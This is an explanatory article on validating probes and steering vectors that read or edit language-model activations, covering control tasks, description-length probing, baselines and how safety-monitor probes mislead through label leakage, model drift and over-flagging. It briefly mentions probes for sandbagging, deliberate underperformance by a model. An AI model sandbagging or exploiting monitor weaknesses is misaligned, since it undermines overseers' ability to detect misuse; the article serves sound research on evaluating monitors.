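# How to validate probes and steering vectors that read or edit a language model's internal representations

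## What are probes and steering vectors, and what would make one valid?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it contains a harmful request, from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to those internal numbers to change what the model writes. Both rest on the assumption that a property people care about corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states. A probe measures how far the model's state lies along that direction, and a steering vector shifts the state along it.

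The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer of image-recognition networks, and compared these classifiers to thermometers that take readings in many places without influencing the model. The practice is slightly older. In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes these as perhaps the earliest examples.

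Early questions about language models were mostly linguistic, but AI companies now also use probes as safety monitors, mainly because they cost less to run than a second language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts text monitors, in which a second language model reads the first model's inputs and outputs, with activation monitors, which are lightweight classifiers that reuse computation the first model has already done. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a second model of comparable capability could double the cost of serving each request. That work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers consider a linear probe on Claude Sonnet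 4 as the first stage in a cascade of classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

When researchers used probes only to describe networks, misreading a probe's score undermined a paper's conclusion. The same mistake in a monitor lets harmful requests through or blocks legitimate ones, and the operator may be slow to notice if the only evidence about the probe is the test set that overstated its performance.

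### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width; in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update from the vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the update to what was already there:

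h₍ℓ₊₁₎ = h₍ℓ₎ + u₍ℓ₎

Here h₍ℓ₎ is the vector that enters layer ℓ and u₍ℓ₎ is that layer's update. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. A single coordinate often has no meaning a person could name, but linear probing relies on the hypothesis that models encode many concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates.

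### Building a probe

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) builds a probe for harmful requests using a fairly standard recipe. It starts with labelled prompts, here the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test suite. By design, the same alarming words appear in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is labelled safe and "How can I kill a person?" is labelled unsafe.

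Tsatsos feeds each prompt to the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the residual stream after a chosen layer. A prompt has many tokens and the probe needs one vector, so Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens. Other researchers use only the last token or average over the whole prompt. Tsatsos then standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise a few coordinates with very large values would dominate.

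The probe itself is a logistic regression. It gives each activation x a score

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and converts the score into a probability of "harmful", σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far x extends along it. An activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score at all.

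A probe's score on its training prompts is not evidence that it works, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can separate 450 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. The researcher therefore fits the probe on some of the prompts and scores it on the rest. Tsatsos uses a stricter split than a random one, holding out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart so that no type appears in both the training and test sets. The researcher must also choose the layer using only the training prompts, because picking the layer with the best test score would let the test labels influence the probe's design.

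The usual summary of held-out performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose three held-out harmful prompts score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and −1.2. There are nine pairs to compare:

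| Harmful score | against 0.6 | against 0.3 | against −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The credits total 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all six would not change it. But a monitor needs a threshold. At logistic regression's default threshold of zero, this probe flags all three harmful prompts and two of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 eliminates the false alarms but misses one harmful prompt, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

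### From a direction to a steering vector

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = (mean activation of harmful prompts) − (mean activation of harmless prompts)

The difference-of-means probe scores a new activation x as v·x, where v is the mean harmful activation minus the mean harmless one. For example, suppose a model of width two has activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) on two harmful prompts, with mean (4, 2), and (1, 2) and (1, 0) on two harmless prompts, with mean (1, 1). Then v = (3, 1), so the harmful prompts score 10 and 18, and the harmless ones score 5 and 3.

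Logistic regression on the same data will generally find a different direction from v, the difference between the class means, because it also accounts for how the activations spread around those means. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹v. These weights point along v when the spread is equal in all directions, which is rare in real activations. Two probes for the same property in the same model can therefore have similar scores but quite different directions.

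To turn v into a steering vector, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The later layers then compute from the altered vector, which may change the text the model writes. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards "harmless". The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the vector.

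With α = 1, the harmless activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 3), and its score on the difference-of-means probe rises from 5 to 15. Adding αv to any activation h raises the score by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v, because v·(h + αv) = v·h + α‖v‖². The score would rise even if the later layers didn't use the direction at all, so a higher probe score at the layer of the intervention is not evidence that steering worked. That evidence has to come from the model's outputs, including outputs that the vector was not supposed to change.

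### Five claims behind one score

Validity in measurement theory belongs to the interpretation of a score, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) carries this idea over to probes. On that view nobody can validate a probe as such, only a particular claim about what its score means. Belinkov's notation helps to keep the claims apart. Belinkov writes the performance of a probe as

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

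where g is the probe, f is the model, D_O is the data on which the model's developers trained it, and D_P is the dataset on which the researcher trains and tests the probe. A result depends on all four. To make the point, Belinkov takes an invented score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low, which nobody can answer without something to compare it with. For a current language model, D_O includes the fine-tuning data as well as the original mass of text, and the choice of layer and token position affects the result too.

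Suppose a probe for harmful requests reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out prompts. The weakest claim its builder might make is that harmfulness is decodable, meaning that this kind of classifier can recover the label from activations at this layer. Held-out AUROC is direct evidence for that, but a flexible probe can learn a lot from its training labels alone. Researchers measure this effect with control tasks, which use random labels.

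Decodability concerns the form in which information is available. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture written as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can readily use only the picture. Similarly, no layer of a network can add information about the input. Gao applies this argument to monitors. A fixed model's activations are a function of the text it has received, so an unrestricted reader of that text could in principle do at least as well as any probe. A high probe score is therefore not evidence that the model has privileged knowledge. A low score is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the property, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

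A stronger claim is that the probe reads harmfulness and not something that tends to accompany it, such as violent vocabulary or an imperative tone. *Decodability Is Not Validity* calls the accompanying feature a nuisance attribute. In its example of restaurant reviews, the target is sentiment about the service and the nuisance is sentiment about the food. The two are correlated in real reviews, so a valid service score may well correlate with opinions of the food. But the score should not change when only the reviewer's opinion of the food changes. Accuracy on ordinary reviews cannot test this, because a probe that read sentiment about the food would be nearly as accurate as one that read sentiment about the service.

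Another claim is that the result would replicate. If another researcher refits the probe on a new sample of prompts, the new probe should rank prompts in much the same way. Anyone who interprets the direction itself also needs the two directions to be similar. The two probes may disagree because, when a probe has more weights than training prompts, many settings of w fit the training set equally well. The original probe, with w and b unchanged, should also work on prompts that other people wrote for other purposes. A random split of one dataset is a poor test of this because the two halves share authors, templates and topics.

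Operators of monitors also rely on the claim, often unstated, that the probe will keep working after the developer updates the model. A probe's weights w are d numbers that have meaning only relative to the model's own coordinates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to the geometry of one checkpoint (one saved version of the model's weights). Further training can move the representation, which is called drift, and a probe can then lose accuracy even though neither the probe nor the inputs have changed.

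The last claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that what the probe reads contributes to the model's refusals or other behaviour. Belinkov objects that researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, without using the model's own predictions. The probe may therefore find information that has no influence on a given behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws the same distinction for probes that detect truthfulness. Improving D_P or g can't fix this, so testing the claim requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes the direction from the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Steering is also an intervention, but a large α can push activations to values they never reach in normal operation, so a response to steering is weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does.

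Few applications need all five claims. A researcher who wants to explain how one model refuses requests needs evidence that the model uses the direction, but doesn't need the finding to hold for later versions. A company that filters requests can use a probe that reads a correlate, provided the correlate holds in its own traffic and attackers cannot easily break it, but the probe must keep working after the model is updated. The company also needs things that none of the five claims cover. Gao reserves the term "alarm-policy validity" for monitors with a threshold fixed in advance on independent data, a measured rate of false alarms, and a definition of the unit each alarm applies to, whether a request or a whole task.

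## Does a high score come from the model or from the probe?

A probe has its own weights, which researchers train on labels for the property they hope to find in the model. Part of any score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than what the model computed. Computational linguists debated how to measure that part in 2019 and 2020, when most probes targeted grammatical properties. Their tests also apply to probes for harmfulness or deception, though control tasks need some adapting.

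### Why a perfect fit is no evidence

Take n activations with d coordinates each, and toss a coin to give each one a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear probe separates the two groups perfectly if its weights and offset satisfy

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for any outcome of the coin flips. The 450 XSTest prompts and a model of width 4,096 give 450 equations in 4,097 unknowns.

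For example, in the plane, where d is 2, a line can divide three points in all eight possible ways, but it can divide the corners of a square in only 14 of the 16, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Beyond the limit, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce falls gradually. By Cover's counting theorem, it is still exactly half when n = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 prompts for this model.

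A difference-of-means probe is computed without optimisation, but its training score is hardly more reliable than an optimised probe's, because each training point contributes to its own class mean. Suppose the activations were independent noise with equal variance in each of d coordinates, and the n training points were labelled at random. Each point would still score, on average, about √(d/n) standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold. With 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, that is about three standard deviations, enough to classify over 99% of the training prompts correctly. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the actual figure would be lower.

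Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of fitting, because either probe would be right only about half the time on new prompts with new coin-toss labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports results for 1,272 small neural-network probes on six language models. A probe's top-10 score is the share of examples whose correct answer is among its ten best guesses. On training data, 591 of the probes scored at least 0.95. On test data, only 165 of those 591 reached 0.50, and the other 426 fell below 0.10.

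But a held-out set can't reveal memorisation when the memorised items appear in both the training set and the held-out set. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner in English text. A part-of-speech probe could do very well on new sentences by identifying each word from its activation and assigning the tag that the word had in training.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a test for whether a high score comes from the model or from the probe. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, and newspaper sentences that linguists had tagged with 45 parts of speech. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Love" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, whatever its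 real role.

The labels are random, so ELMo cannot have learned them in its own training. But they are consistent from sentence to sentence, so a probe that memorises words can still score well on held-out text. Its ceiling is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

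Their results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent, include the following:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one could reproduce nearly any assignment of tags to words, so readers can learn very little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

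A control task tests for only one shortcut, memorising labels word by word. A harmfulness probe that responded to violent vocabulary in general would score low on the control task and high on the real one, so it would look highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, and is too generous in taking a high value to mean that the representation encodes the property.

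Most safety probes score whole prompts, and no prompt occurs twice, so the control has to attach its random labels to something that does recur, such as a template, a topic or a position, instead of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a good example. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else about a state does. A probe that beats this second control can therefore tell successful states from failed ones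 at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The alternative is to keep units that appear in the training data out of the test data. Tsatsos did this by holding out whole types of prompt, so a probe could not raise its test score by memorising the label for each type.

### Measuring the effort in bits

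Selectivity depends on settings such as the size of the hidden layer, which researchers have to tune by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs to reach it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and the measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. The message is short when a probe can learn from few examples how the activations relate to the labels.

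In the online version of this code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, where t_S is the size of the dataset. She sends the first block with no model at all, at log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit after each block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

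where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe fitted on the first tᵢ examples gives to the correct labels of the next block.

Suppose eight prompts, each belonging to one of two classes, are split into blocks that end at examples 2, 4 and 8. The first two labels take 2 bits. If the probe fitted on them gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, those two take 0.64 bits together. If the probe fitted on the first four examples gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.95, those four take 0.30 bits together. In total, the labels take 2.94 bits, compared with 8 without a probe. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, no probe could be expected to need fewer than 8 bits, and an overconfident one would need more.

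On the same data as Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov needed 96 kilobits to encode the real tags at ELMo's first contextual layer and 515 to encode the random ones. The advantage of code length over accuracy is clearest at the embedding layer, where each word has one fixed vector. A large probe on that layer scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and code length in none.

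Code length still depends on the researcher's choices. A second version of the method counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and that number depends on a prior, which is an assumption made beforehand about which weights are likely. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher could always pick a prior that favours a preferred probe. The online version needs no explicit prior, but its result depends on the kind of probe and how the researcher trains it.

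### The information-theoretic objection

A more radical criticism is that simple probes are a mistake in the first place. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information an activation R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe q, which may be a poor predictor, leaves an average uncertainty H_q(T | R) that is never smaller than H(T | R). Hence

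I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large, and have no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also don't have to decide whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task, because the two aren't mutually exclusive.

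The same reasoning then undermines probing. Gao argues, in the case of monitors, that a model cannot add information to its input. Applied to probes, this gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where S is the sentence. If different sentences never produce identical activations, a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, the original sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would then measure only how well sentences predict labels, which tells us nothing about the model.

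As a substitute, Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more information a probe could extract from BERT, an early transformer, than from fastText vectors, which ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT had an advantage in only five of eleven languages, and for grammatical relations its largest advantage was about 12%, in English. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be negative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error comes from differences in how well the two probes fit their respective data, so the estimate is reliable only when they fit about equally well.

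The usual reply is that probing is about how information is represented, as in Alain and Bengio's picture of a lion, not whether it is present. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, gives the example of a camera. Researchers can train a network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera learned to classify images. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that a model may make syntax easier to extract, but they add that nobody had yet properly defined ease of extraction, and they call for work on it. Code length is one possible definition.

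Judging a representation only by how easily a probe can read it also leads to absurd results. When *Pareto Probing* compared representations using only the simplest probes, the best was a one-hot code, which just numbers the words in the vocabulary. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and a probe can easily read that identity from the code. *Pareto Probing* proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes and comparing the curves. One measure of complexity it suggests is a probe's accuracy on its training set after the labels have been shuffled.

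A control task doesn't isolate the probe's contribution either, because a representation carries the identity of the word, and the word determines the random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the most selective method. Hewitt and Liang's results also fit the explanation that probes use word identity, although they had reasoned that a representation can carry nothing about random labels. The same linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at the second, where word identity is harder to read. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers.

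Using only simple probes can also miss information that is present in the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations while it is still reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, little better than guessing. A probe with an attention mechanism, which can weigh many token positions at once, reached 87.98% on the real answers and only 28.24% on random labels.

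How much this matters depends on the claim. An operator who only wants to catch harmful requests can follow Pimentel and colleagues and deploy the most accurate probe that generalises. A researcher who claims that a model represents harmfulness as a direction needs a simple probe to succeed, along with some evidence that the model's training put the information in that form.

### Shuffled labels, random projections and untrained networks

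Three further baselines each randomise a different part of the experiment.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What becomes random | What a high baseline score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, probe, number of labels in each class | The pairing of activations with labels | Leakage between training and test data, or luck from trying many settings |
| Random projection | Trained model, labels, type of probe | The few combinations of coordinates that the probe sees | The property survives heavy compression |
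| Untrained network | Inputs, labels, architecture, probe | Some or all of the model's weights | Training was not needed to make the property readable |

Shuffling labels prompt by prompt is a weaker test than a control task. Nothing a probe learns from the shuffled training labels helps it predict the test labels, so even a very large probe should score at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a typical result from a task that involved tracking whether a running count was odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.9997 to 1.000, while those trained on labels shuffled between sequences averaged 0.498 to 0.502. Such a result makes a faulty evaluation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the probe lacks the capacity to memorise.

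The shuffled-label test is better at detecting luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, it averaged 0.557 across the sixteen combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one of them. The real probes scored higher, at 0.71 to 0.77, so luck alone doesn't explain their scores. But anyone who reports the best of many layers should compare it with the best shuffled-label layer, chosen in the same way, instead of with 0.5.

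Researchers can also make the shuffle stricter. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which traces when word categories become readable during a small model's training, labels move only between tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so a probe that used those features would keep its advantage in the control. With B shuffles, a standard estimate of the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

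That study used 20 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048.

A random projection multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix of random numbers and leaves, say, 64 features. A linear probe on 64 features can fit every labelling of at most 65 points in general position, so the projection removes most of the capacity in the opening calculation. It also keeps a good deal of real information, so the score of a probe trained on it should not be treated as chance level. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used random projections, shuffled labels and a classifier trained on the words of the scenario as controls when they probed five language models for factors in moral judgement, such as whether a person acted intentionally. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. The full probes generally beat the 64-feature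 versions, and in the three larger models they also beat the word-based classifier at most layers.

Untrained networks are the most troublesome of these baselines because probes often score well on them. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech from the output with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 97.0% from the trained model's second layer. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, and a probe can undo much of the scrambling.

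*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the analysis lacked a statistical correction. The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using the p-value formula above with copies in place of shuffles. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might well detect a difference. The result does show that a probe can beat 50% on sentiment without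 a trained model.

The gap between trained and untrained models is wider for more recent models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same procedure for finding readable features to trained and untrained versions of three models with about four to seven billion parameters. The trained versions reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained ones. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

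If a probe also scores high on an untrained model, the trained model may still have the property, but the quantity of interest becomes the difference between the two scores. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised every layer above them. When classifying how two nouns are related, probes scored 55.8% on the embeddings alone, 69.1% after the random layers and 75.2% after the trained ones. Mixing in context with random weights therefore accounted for about two thirds of the trained layers' improvement over the embeddings.

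### Several controls on one probe

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of empathy in language models, reports a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions, together with several baselines on the same split of the data:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Nearest class mean, at a selected layer | 52.1 |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 |
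| Classifier on word frequencies, no model | 54.6 |
| Linear probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe scores more than 50 points above both chance and the shuffled-label baseline. A text-only baseline, which is a classifier that only counts words, gets 44.6 of those points without any language model. This comparison therefore supports attributing at most the remaining 9 points to the model's processing.

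The study's probe already reached 58.7% when trained on 80 examples per emotion, a quarter of the full set. A property that a linear probe can learn from so few examples would also have a fairly short description length. The baselines do not include an untrained network, so some of the 9 points could come from mixing in context, which even a network with random weights does. Most of the improvement in Voita and Titov's noun-relation task came from this.

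## Is the probe reading the concept or the wording of its examples?

The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* beat a word-counting classifier by only 9 points, which is unsurprising because descriptions of emotions naturally contain emotional words. Harmful intent depends less on particular words, but word counts can separate harmful from harmless examples just as well if the two sets come from different authors or follow different templates. A probe that learns those differences in wording will score well on held-out examples from the same dataset, but it may miss harmful requests in plain language and flag harmless ones that sound alarming.

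### How labels leak into the text

A label leaks when a feature of the text other than the concept predicts it, and the most familiar such feature is vocabulary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word frequencies reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), which it attributes to slurs, harmful keywords and the stock phrases of attacks. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a resulting problem in monitoring, where probes that score text as it arrives often flag legitimate biology questions because of their terminology.

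The length and format of examples can also reveal their labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found both problems in their own audit of safety probes. In a scenario that varied the persona in a conversation, response length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 to 0.71 on three other models. The probe beat length only on Mistral, by 2.5 points. In another scenario, the text wrapped around each request contained an item number that correlated with the label. A paraphrasing check missed this because it reworded the requests but kept the numbered wrapper, and the AUROC fell by only 0.7 points.

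An example's source often reveals its label too. Li and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection of prompts for testing safety training, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Any difference between the two collections, even in punctuation, therefore predicts harmfulness. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which malicious-prompt classifiers had an AUROC 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than under ordinary cross-validation. The dataset-specific features Fomin identified did not causally account for this gap, though source cues are an obvious possible cause.

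System prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, leak labels in studies of misbehaviour. To get examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a researcher may tell the model in the system prompt to underperform. A probe trained on those examples can succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the sandbagging.

Control tasks miss all of these leaks, as they miss violent vocabulary, because random labels are unrelated to length, format or source either, so a leak raises selectivity. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), for example, probes on 22 language models predicted which of four grades of evidence supported a medical claim. Their median AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.448 for probes trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only the words of the claims reached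 0.789.

### The text-only baseline

The usual text-only baseline combines logistic regression with TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". TF-IDF turns a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the training vocabulary. In the version that Tsatsos used, a word that occurs c times in a prompt, and in n of the N training prompts, gets the value

(1 + ln c) × (1 + ln((1 + N)/(1 + n)))

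With 450 training prompts, a word that occurs once in a prompt gets a value of 1.41 if 299 of the prompts contain it, and 6.01 if only two do. The software then rescales each prompt's list of values to length one. Logistic regression learns a weight for each word, as a probe learns a weight for each coordinate of the activation. The two classifiers differ only in their input, so the gap between their scores estimates what the activations add to word counts.

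In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the more common label. The paper reports the margin over the stronger of the two. The rule is sensible, but the margin depends on the baseline's features and how much training data it gets. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.679 from single words and 0.728 from sequences of three to five characters. The toxicity baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. A classifier that counts words has to learn from its labels that "awful" and "dreadful" are similar, whereas a probe gets this from the language model's training. Part of a probe's margin may therefore come from information about synonyms.

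The margin also varies by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a classifier based on activations beat one based on word frequencies by 13 points on sentiment, reaching 0.97. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that classify steps in a model's written reasoning beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. However, text-only classification was slightly better at detecting the steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stock phrases. The margin on one property is therefore a poor predictor of the margin on another, even within the same model.

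### Matched contrasts

A matched contrast keeps the wording nearly the same and changes the property. XSTest does this for harmfulness, with questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Its safe prompts fall into ten types, including homonyms, figurative language and historical events. Tsatsos found that length predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. The matching isn't perfect, since the character-based classifier reached 0.728.

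Tsatsos compared probes on four base models (models before instruction tuning) with that classifier. All the classifiers were trained only on XSTest, then tested on XSTest and a second set from OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals. The OR-Bench set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful.

| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Margin over text | OR-Bench AUROC | Margin over text | Benign but harmful-sounding prompts flagged |
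|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text classifier in all eight test folds for every model, so they were reading something that the text classifier could not. For most models, this advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench. The text classifier's score fell by 0.09, to 0.640, while the probes' scores fell by 0.09 to 0.24, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. The probes and the text classifier were all trained on XSTest, and a text classifier trained on OR-Bench might well score higher there.

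The flag rates suggest that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. At their default threshold, they caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. When Tsatsos ranked the same toxic prompts against those Alpaca instructions, the AUROC rose to between 0.944 and 0.998. The probes would therefore have looked nearly perfect if the harmless class had contained only everyday instructions.

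### Editing the prompts

Researchers can also start from an existing dataset and change its wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the frequencies of short word sequences in each class, exceeded 95% on most of those datasets.

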